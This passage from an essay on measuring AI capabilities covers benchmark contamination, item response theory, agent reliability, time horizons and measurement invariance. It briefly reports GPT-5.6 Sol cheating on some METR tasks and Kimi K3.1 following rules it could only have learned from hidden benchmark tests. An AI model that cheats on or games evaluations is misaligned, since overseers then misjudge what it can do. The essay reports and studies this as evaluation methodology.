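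An excuse for a failed test deserves weight if someone can name the obstacle and show that removing it helps. Firestone gives an example where several excuses failed. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks solved many other visual problems but did little or no better than chance on this one. In one version, people learned the task from six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight didn't explain the result, and neither did a restricted list of labels, since people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The task also wasn't unique to humans, since ducklings and pigeons can do similar ones. Some other test might still reveal the ability in those networks, but after so many failed excuses, the burden of proof is on whoever thinks so.

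To excuse a failure, the obstacle must also be separate from the capability. In a dispute over whether models can reason by analogy, researchers asked models to complete patterns of letters, and the models did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap between models and people. Poor counting would excuse the models if the claim is that they can recognize the pattern, but not if the claim is that they can solve such puzzles unaided.

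Help can also replace part of the capability in less obvious ways. McFadyen and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of up to 999 answers submitted during an attempt is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when they told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. A model that needs this feedback can find the right answer but can't always recognise it, so it is little use to someone who doesn't know the answer either.

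A tester who has tried the plausible remedies can still reach a useful negative conclusion if the conclusion names them. Others can check a claim such as "The model failed with up to ten million tokens, with and without code", and they can overturn it if they find a better method. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, the tester must also assume that a capable model would have succeeded under at least one of those conditions.

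### The expert who has seen every vase

Successes need similar scrutiny. Kevin, the vase expert in Harding and Sharadin's example, could judge one vase correctly by guessing. He is unlikely to guess ten in a row correctly, since the chance of that is about 1 in 1,024. But he may have seen every vase before and remembered its label, or he may be using a shortcut that happens to work on the test, such as calling every worn vase a forgery.

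Repeating the test won't expose either of these, so the tester has to change the vases. Suppose half of every collection is forged, and in the first collection every forgery is worn and no genuine vase is. The table shows how many vases each kind of expert would get right.

| | Same vases again | New vases, forgeries still worn | New vases, wear unrelated to forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | About half | About half | About half |
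| Remembers the labels | All | About half | About half |
| Sorts by wear | All | All | About half |
| Can detect forgeries | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Testing an expert on new vases will catch one who remembers the old labels, but not one who sorts by wear. Similarly, if new benchmark questions share a giveaway with the old ones, a model that relies on it will pass again.

Harding and Sharadin add that if Kevin had memorised all Ming vases, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries, just as Block's machine can add the numbers in its complete table of sums.

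### Leaked and rewritten questions

Some models have clearly seen benchmark questions before being tested on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which are trained only to continue text. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a question as leaked if the model wrote it out exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, together with the reference answer, when neither appeared in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 80.1% of the word problems in GSM8K. In one HumanEval problem, it even reproduced the typo "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1% of the HumanEval problems and 0.8% of the GSM8K problems.

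To measure how much leaks raised scores, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from the highest of the four models to the lowest. This is far too harsh a measure of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. These figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions right and about 86% of the others. Some of the others may also have leaked, since a model can remember a question without reciting it perfectly. Only new questions can therefore show how much the leaks helped.

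A benchmark called MaxxBench comes closer to this. It takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and changes their requirements or starting code, then updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports these results for two recent models:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

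Both models still solved nearly two-thirds or more of the altered tasks, so they weren't relying only on memory of the originals. Some of the drop may have come from the extra requirements, which can make a task harder. Differences in difficulty are even harder to rule out when the two sets of tasks are unrelated. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests contamination as one cause, but DeepSWE may also be much harder.

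The kind of mistake a model makes can reveal more than a drop in its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recounts an experiment in which Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. On one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the ranges that the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices. A musician might guess those, since vocal ranges are fairly standard. But when researchers edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain as a guess.

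Evidence about other leading models is mixed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it. The models succeeded more often on established benchmarks than on newly written questions, which suggests they had seen some of the old ones. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of Korean exam questions to complete and found no strong sign of memorisation. But the models usually didn't try to reproduce the rest, so their failure is weak evidence that they couldn't.

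A grader can also produce false passes without any leak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but wrote stricter tests for half of them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs and lowered the scores of the top five agents by an average of 14.6 points. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of people who maintain software. A pass on the automated test can therefore overstate how useful an agent is now. But METR doesn't conclude from maintainers' rejections that agents are incapable of acceptable work, since they might produce it with better elicitation or human feedback.

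### Reading the pattern of results

Repeating a test is the simplest protection against luck. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 5% chance of getting the right answer by luck will succeed at least once in five attempts about 23% of the time, but at least twice only about 2% of the time. Repetition also protects against slips, because a model that normally succeeds half the time will fail all five attempts only about 3% of the time.

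Repeating a test can't reveal a cause that is present every time, such as a memorised answer or a token limit. To find such a cause, a tester has to vary the questions and conditions and see which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 88 of 100 six-digit sums right. If it misses a different dozen on each repeat, it is making slips. If it always misses the same dozen, but gets them right when it has room to write out its working, the test didn't allow enough room. If it misses them in every format and at every token budget, and all of them involve a carry across four columns, it probably lacks a reliable way of handling long carries.

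In one failed answer reported in *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a model labelled a sequence correctly except for one borderline case, which looks like a slip. In a more common type of failure, models handled parts of a spatial problem but didn't satisfy the constraints on the whole. This type remained common even when the models had tools to do the calculations, which makes a missing capability more likely.

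When a model succeeds, changing a number in the question, as in Harding and Sharadin's check for "trying", can also reveal that it is reciting a published sum, because a reciting model may repeat the original answer. Longer answers and more random sampling can also help expose recitation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which deliberately trained models on test questions, found that both hurt the performance of contaminated models more than that of others. If accuracy holds up on new questions, in several formats, and with the likely giveaways removed, luck and memory are poor explanations, and the success is probably real.

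A model can also have both the capability and memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that learned a general method for modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Its memorised answers kept interfering with new sums until further training removed them. A tester who saw only its mistakes on those sums could easily have concluded that it had memorised answers without learning a general method.

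## Capabilities that come in degrees

If a model has a sound method of adding but its memorised answers interfere, it can add to some extent. Most capabilities come in degrees like this, but a model either passes a test or fails it. A tester who says that a model has a capability exactly when it passes must first decide how much of the capability counts as having it.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on controlling a simulated robot in ten household and industrial tasks. On each task, a model practised in five scenes, kept its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. All three can drive a humanoid if that means succeeding at least 40% of the time, but only Astra can if the required rate is 50%, and none can if it is 70%.

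Whether an episode passes also depends on cut-offs. To pass the coffee task, the robot must pour at least 150 ml through the dripper and spill at most 5%, so a robot that pours 149 ml and spills nothing fails. The plant-watering task allows up to 20% to be spilled. When Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for incomplete work, Astra's score rises from 61 to 71.0.

### Where to draw the line

Suppose a tester ran thousands of episodes to learn four models' true success rates, then compared those rates with the models' scores on a test of 100 episodes.

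| Model | True success rate | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 71% |
| B | 62% | 57% |
| C | 58% | 63% |
| D | 43% | 45% |

If the tester draws the line at 50% for both columns, score and capability match perfectly, since A, B and C are above it on both and D is below. At 60% there are two exceptions, because B has the capability but fails, and C passes without having it. At 70% the match is perfect again, and at 44% the only exception is D, which passes without having the capability. Whether a model is a counterexample to the strict view therefore depends partly on where the tester draws the line. A tester who chooses after seeing the results can often avoid exceptions by putting the line in a wide gap between models.

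Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a model as incapable of solving a problem if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, and as capable if its chance is at least 12.5%. The lower threshold comes from running 128 attempts, because a model that fails them all probably has a success rate below 3/128. The upper threshold means one success in eight attempts on average. That is generous, since a model exactly at the threshold would fail all eight about a third of the time, which is too unreliable for a job like totalling a company's invoices.

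The two lines matter in a dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns a reward for each correct answer. Some researchers think this training gives models new capabilities, and others think it only brings out existing ones. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in unfamiliar systems of algebra, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

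Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can make a moderate improvement look like a leap. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, it solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time (0.3<sup>5</sup>). If training raises the chance per step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has gained a new capability, but even before training, it would probably have solved the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Both sides can agree that the success rate rose about seventyfold, but whether they call the capability new depends on how high a success rate they require before saying a model has it.

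### From a step to a curve

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described a kind of test on which score and level match exactly. The questions run from easy to hard, and anyone who passes one question also passes every easier one. A Guttman scale for addition might look like this:

| Level | 1-digit sum | 2-digit sum | 4-digit sum | 8-digit sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
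| 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 |

Four questions allow 16 patterns of pass and fail, but only these five can occur on a Guttman scale. Passing the 4-digit sum is therefore both necessary and sufficient for having reached level 3, and a score of 3 shows which sums a model got right. If even one model passes the 8-digit sum but fails the 4-digit one, the questions don't form a Guttman scale. Real models can easily produce such patterns, either because they slip or because they have particular difficulties, such as GPT-5's with lengths that aren't multiples of three.

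Item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed later, replaces the step from fail to pass with a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*P* is the chance that a system passes an item, *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and the table shows how it changes when ability is lower or higher.

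| Ability compared with difficulty | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below | 12% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| One unit below | 27% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above | 73% | 95% | 99.995% |

As a grows, the curve gets closer to Guttman's step. In the limit, where a is infinite and luck plays no part, a system passes an item exactly when it has enough ability. With a = 1, a system well below the required ability still passes about one time in eight.

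A long test restores some of the sharpness. On a test of 100 equally difficult items, all with a = 1, and a pass mark of 50, a system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty practically never fails the test, although it gets about 27 items wrong. A system only a tenth of a unit above fails more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 items and a pass mark of 5,000, that system would practically always pass, but one a hundredth of a unit above would fail about three times in ten. Adding items narrows the range of abilities that the test misclassifies but never eliminates it.

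*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) covers three versions of the curve. The Rasch model, the simplest, gives every item the same steepness. The two-parameter model lets steepness vary by item, and the three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing. On a question with four options, the floor raises the chance of a correct answer from 12% to 34% for a system whose ability is two units below the question's difficulty.

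The drawback of giving items different slopes is that their curves can cross. Suppose one item has b = 0 and a = 0.5, and another has b = 1 and a = 3. A system of ability 0 passes the first item 50% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A system of ability 2 passes the first item 73% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The second item is harder than the first for weak systems but easier for strong ones, so the items no longer have a single order of difficulty, even on average.

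### Where the difficulties come from

Researchers fit these curves to a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, and some of the results can be missing. According to Truong and Koyejo, 11.2% are missing from a table of 72 models and 1,055 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, because older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions of the benchmark. An item response model can still put all 72 models on one scale by accounting for the difficulty of the problems each was tested on.

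That adjustment is only as good as the estimated difficulties. Voudouris and colleagues object that these estimates depend on which systems took the test. A high difficulty estimate (b) means only that many of those systems failed the item, and adding stronger systems or removing weak ones changes the estimates. But a model's capability cannot depend on which other models someone tested. Voudouris and colleagues think this risk is particularly serious in AI, where there are few models and they resemble one another.

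The objection is weaker if the Rasch model is true, because testing a stronger group then shifts all the estimates by the same amount, apart from random error. It is more serious when different kinds of system find different items hard. Suppose older models get an eight-digit sum right 80% of the time and a short sum with bars between its digits right 50% of the time, while newer models get them right 50% and 80% of the time, respectively. A new model takes only the sum with bars and gets it right half the time. From those same answers, the tester will predict that it gets the eight-digit sum right 80% of the time if the difficulties come from the older models, but 20% if they come from the newer ones.

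Voudouris and colleagues accept item response models whose item difficulties have a basis in theory, as some do in psychology. In one type of memory test, people memorise a list while dealing with distracting items between its entries. Theory predicts, before anyone takes the test, that it will be harder when the distractors are the memorised items in a different order than when they are in the same order.

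For addition, a tester might set the difficulty b to a constant, plus one weight times the number of digits, plus another times the number of close carries. This is an example of the linear logistic test model, which Voudouris and colleagues mention as an exception to their criticism that fitted difficulties don't extend to new tasks. The formula gives a difficulty even for sums that no model has attempted. The tester still has to estimate the weights from results, so the choice of systems still matters. But if the weights differ greatly between older and newer models, the tester can see that the theory of difficulty doesn't fit both. Fitting a single difficulty for each item would hide that disagreement.

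### Doing a task once and doing it every time

A model's level is the difficulty of the tasks it can do, and its reliability is how consistently it succeeds at that level. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks will complete eight independent tasks in a row only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). To complete all eight 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 98.7% on each.

Very different agents can average 90%. One might have a 90% chance of completing each task, while another always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the other one. The table gives the chance that each agent succeeds eight times in a row.

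| | Eight different tasks | One task, eight times |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 43% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 43% | 90% |

The second agent is much more useful to a business that repeats the same job, because a trial run shows whether it can do that job. A successful trial of the first agent is little evidence that its next attempt will succeed.

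Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA (165 tasks for a general assistant) and τ-bench (simulated customer service for an airline). If an agent completes a task in a proportion p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent in the table has a consistency of 0.64, and the second has 1.

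All the models had low consistency, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

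Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of capability, but consistency can't be fully independent of it. An agent that succeeds in 95% of all its runs has a consistency of at least 0.81, however its failures are spread. At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. The two measures therefore converge as accuracy nears 100%, and separating them is most informative on tasks that agents still often fail. The small number of tasks is another limit. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work found errors in the other 24.

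Neither measure shows how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average.

Multiplying success rates also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave agents ordinary computer tasks with and without added hazards, such as a message from someone else asking for a change. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the tasks in one attempt without the hazards, but only 44% with them, even counting the best of four attempts. If its failures had been random, the extra attempts would have let it complete many more of the tasks.

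### Task length at different success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's level of capability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits an item response curve with task length in place of difficulty, as its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

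For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% thus cuts the length of task that GPT-5 "can do" by more than four fifths. If the same curve held for the shortest tasks, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

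Which model ranks first also depends on the success rate required. According to tdo, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon before GPT-5, at 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes, so Grok 4 was behind o3 at that success rate.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance on each task can be higher or lower. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks formed a Guttman scale ordered by length, GPT-5 would have completed every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Luck explains some of the departure from that pattern, but the tasks GPT-5 always completed must differ from those it never completed in something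 besides length.

The latest models are harder to measure because they can do nearly all the tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* has the same difficulty with a different set of tasks, which models do without writing out their reasoning. It puts Astra's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour.

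The definition of success can matter even more than the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Metavert gives its horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

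### Order without distance

Recent progress looks explosive when measured by time horizons, but steady on other measures. Both kinds of measure can rank the models correctly, even if they give different sizes for the gaps between them. Similarly, a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks shows which of two cups of tea is hotter, but not how much hotter.

Measurement theorists classify scales by which comparisons their numbers allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that measures of AI capability are only ordinal.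 The scores themselves are on a ratio scale, since six correct answers on a mathematics test are 50% more than four, but someone who gets six out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

Suppose three models have time horizons of one, two and four hours. The second improvement is twice as large as the first when measured in hours, but equal to it when measured in doublings. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the results don't show which scale spaces them correctly. According to the essay, if capability rose in proportion to the horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

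Item response theory uses a curve to convert scores into units of ability, but researchers choose the curve's shape largely by convention. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve, with whole benchmarks in place of individual test items. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. These distances depend on the curve's shape. According to the essay, other curves fit the results about as well and imply different distances. Mokken scaling assumes only that the chance of success rises with ability, so it recovers the order of abilities but not the distances between them.

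The units can still predict how often a model will succeed on the next benchmark, if the fitted curve holds there. But equal steps on the index aren't necessarily equal improvements in anything else. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down require equal steps to be equal improvements, while the claim that this year's model is better than last year's requires only that the index rank them correctly.

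### Why the top scorer is often not the best

Even the ranking by score is less reliable among the best models than across the whole range. Suppose score and capability both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9 across models, which is stronger than most correlations in validity research. If two models are picked at random, the higher scorer is the more capable one about 86% of the time. But the top scorer out of 100 models is the most capable of them a little less than half the time.

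The top scorer on a benchmark is often not the most capable model, because a top score usually takes both high capability and some help from other factors, such as luck or familiar questions. The most capable model may have had ordinary luck, and several others are usually close behind it. The more models there are, the more likely it is that one of them will outscore it. Even so, a buyer who picks the top scorer gives up little capability. Among 100 models, the top scorer is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score and about 2.3 above it in capability.

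When models are close in ability, luck alone can keep the best one from getting the top score. Suppose one model has a true success rate of 62%, ten others have 60%, and each answers 100 questions. The best model comes first only about one time in six.

Coming first also doesn't show that a model is good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

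### Checks that do not need an exact match

A tester who gives up on an exact match can still check whether higher scores go with higher capability. One way is to group models by score and see whether success on real work rises from each group to the next. The groups should be large enough that one model's chance result doesn't decide the outcome. If the middle group does better on that work than the top one, something other than the capability is probably raising the top scores.

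A tester can also check the curve against tasks that were not used to fit it. Where the curve predicts 80% success, models should succeed about 80% of the time. The tester should check this separately for short and long tasks, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Even a well-calibrated curve may not help much with a single task. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to predict which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence matched their average success better than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures.

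The margin of error matters most near the threshold for having a capability. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5 to 66 hours. A safety rule for models with a horizon above four hours would therefore apply to it, but the range would not show whether a rule with a 40-hour threshold applied.

If the episodes are treated as a random sample, Astra's 61 successes in the humanoid test give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 70%, which is just enough to say that it succeeds more than half the time. But the episodes came from only ten tasks. Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. On ten different household tasks, Astra's score could easily fall outside that range, and running more episodes of the same ten would not reveal this.

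More episodes do help when the question is about a fixed set of tasks. A tester needs about 400 episodes to distinguish a model that succeeds 55% of the time from one at a 50% threshold, and nearly 10,000 for a model that succeeds 51% of the time. If that is too many to run, the tester can report the result as undecided, as Wang and colleagues do for models between their two thresholds.

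## Capabilities that depend on context

Running more episodes can settle whether a robot pours coffee successfully at least half the time, because people can agree on what a successful pour is. Success at being safe or showing good judgement is harder to define, because it depends on who is using the model and why.

Suppose someone asks two models how much paracetamol would kill an adult. Model X answers in full and Model Y refuses. A hospital pharmacist dealing with an overdose needs the answer, but a homework app for children should not give it.

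| | Hospital pharmacy | Homework app for children |
|---|---|---|
| Model X answers | Safe | Unsafe |
| Model Y refuses | Unsafe | Safe |

A benchmark that counts refusals as safe passes Y, which refuses, and fails X, which answers. Those verdicts are correct in the app but wrong in the hospital, and the opposite marking rule gives verdicts that are correct only in the hospital. No single verdict on either model can be correct in both places. A third model might tell the two users apart and be safe in both places, but a benchmark can give it credit for this only if the questions specify who is asking.

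### Words that leave cases open

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a more general reason why a word may lack a fixed boundary, which he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a term has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. People who use the word "cat" assume that cats don't do such things, so the word's ordinary use doesn't settle whether this animal is a strange cat or a new species.

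Such assumptions sometimes fail. For example, people once assumed that the woman who produced the egg also carried the baby. When technology separated the two roles, asking which woman was the "real" mother became pointless, and people coined terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

"Understands what a haiku is" may be a similar case. People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too, so nobody had to decide which ability the phrase referred to. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often had one ability without the other, and the researchers concluded that those models did not understand. The strict view requires a verdict like this, because a test can be necessary and sufficient for a term only if the term either applies or doesn't apply in every case. But if established use doesn't settle whether the term applies, the verdict is partly a decision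 about how to use the word from now on.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a more exact rule can fix. People can agree, for example, to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The cut-offs for success rates do the same for capabilities that come in degrees. No rule removes open texture completely, because nobody can list in advance every assumption that might fail. A safety benchmark written for chatbots may have detailed rules about what a model may write, but those rules don't cover an agent that deletes a customer's files while freeing up disk space.

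*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Testers need to separate them because more tests can help show what a model would tell a stranger about poisons, but won't help if testers already know exactly what it would say and disagree about whether that is safe. Many philosophers also make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, whose boundaries they expect science to discover. Perhaps research on models' internal workings will discover the boundaries of some capabilities in the same way. That is less likely for good judgement, because which decisions count as good depends partly on what people want from them.

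Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) make a related distinction between pinpoint concepts, such as age, and loosely bounded ones, whose members share only a family resemblance. For example, one doctor may have good judgement because they notice when a diagnosis doesn't fit, and another because they know when to ask for help.

Family resemblance alone doesn't refute the strict view. If good judgement meant having at least three of four listed qualities, no single quality would be necessary, but having at least three would be both necessary and sufficient. The strict view is harder to defend when there is no agreed list, or when people weigh the qualities differently for different purposes. A trading firm may value quick decisions that a hospital would call reckless. Cartwright and Bradburn, in *A Theory of Measurement*, conclude that differences in purposes and values can make a common metric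 very difficult, if not impossible.

### Fixing a meaning for a purpose

The obvious reply is to choose one meaning. Lawyers do this when they replace "home" with "domicile", which statutes define. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a similar procedure for AI, proposed by Wallach and colleagues. Researchers start with the different things people mean by a term such as "mathematical ability". An engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with people. The researchers then fix one meaning for a stated purpose before they build a test and check it against that meaning.

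The pharmacy could define a safe model as one that gives verified staff the correct toxic dose in at least 99% of queries. Even if a score matched that definition very closely, the definition would not cover everything the pharmacy cares about. A model could meet it and still endanger patients by leaving out how soon they need the antidote. The pharmacy would then have to change the definition, and the old scores would not show which models met the new one.

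Comparisons also become harder. If the pharmacy and the homework app each define safety for themselves, a score of 95 on one test and 90 on the other doesn't show which model is safer. The operationists had the same problem, because each new test gave them a new concept. The pharmacy is better off than they were because its definition has a purpose, and experience can show that the definition serves that purpose badly. Fixing a meaning is therefore worthwhile when a particular pharmacy has a decision to make. It works less well for a public leaderboard, whose readers have many purposes and will mostly see only the word "safe".

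### Equal ability, equal scores

Even with a fixed meaning, a score may mean different things for different groups of test-takers. The property that rules this out is measurement invariance. *Position* uses the definition that William Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, g is a group and F is the distribution of scores. The equation has to hold for every level y of the trait and every group. Once we know a test-taker's level of the trait, learning their group should not change our prediction of their score.

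Invariance is a weaker requirement than the strict view, which holds that a score must match the capability in every case. A test that wrongly fails 5% of capable models in every group can still be invariant. If every model in every group passes exactly when it has the capability, the pass-or-fail result is invariant.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) quotes a 1979 definition by Scheuneman, under which a test question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. When their chances differ by group, psychologists call this differential item functioning.

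The answer to 1.250 + 300 is 301.25 if the dot marks a decimal, as in English notation, and 1,550 if it separates thousands, as in German notation. Suppose the answer key accepts only 301.25, and models trained mostly on German text add as well as models trained mostly on English text but read the dot the German way 40% of the time.

| Chance of getting an ordinary sum right | English-trained model on 1.250 + 300 | German-trained model on 1.250 + 300 |
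|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 54% |

If ten of a test's 100 problems use this notation, an English-trained model at the 90% level will average 90, and an equally able German-trained model will average 86.4. If the pass mark is 88, the English-trained model will usually pass and the German-trained model will usually fail.

The comparison has to be between models of equal ability, because a difference in group averages doesn't show bias. Suppose stronger models get an ordinary sum right 90% of the time and weaker models 50% of the time. If 80% of the English-trained models are stronger ones, but only 20% of the German-trained models are, the English-trained group will get the sum right 82% of the time and the German-trained group 58%, even though equally able models do equally well in either language group.

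Testers rarely have a separate measure of ability, so they usually compare test-takers with the same total score on the test itself. This can expose one unfair question among many fair ones, but not a flaw that all the questions share. If every problem used the English decimal point, German-trained models would have lower totals too, and no single question would stand out as unfair.

The method has found problems in human tests. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) compared men and women with the same overall score on a widely used physics test. Eight questions showed large differences, two of them in favour of women. When students took the test before their course, only one question showed a large difference. A question's fairness to a group may therefore depend on when the group takes the test.

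Even if a test is invariant, a pass can be much better evidence of capability in one group than in another, because base rates differ. On the earlier test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a model that passes has a 51% chance of being capable if 10% of its developer's models are capable, but a 90% chance if 50% are.

### Human tests taken by language models

*Position* uses measurement invariance to argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop new ones for them. It compares using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the arm has no pulse.

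Its worked example comes from a personality test that asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The answer to question i depends on the trait through a simple equation:

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

The baseline α<sub>i</sub> is the average answer at trait level zero, the loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε<sub>i</sub> is everything else that affects the answer. A weak form of invariance requires equal loadings in both groups, and a stronger form also requires equal baselines. In a sample of 470 people, this question had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%.

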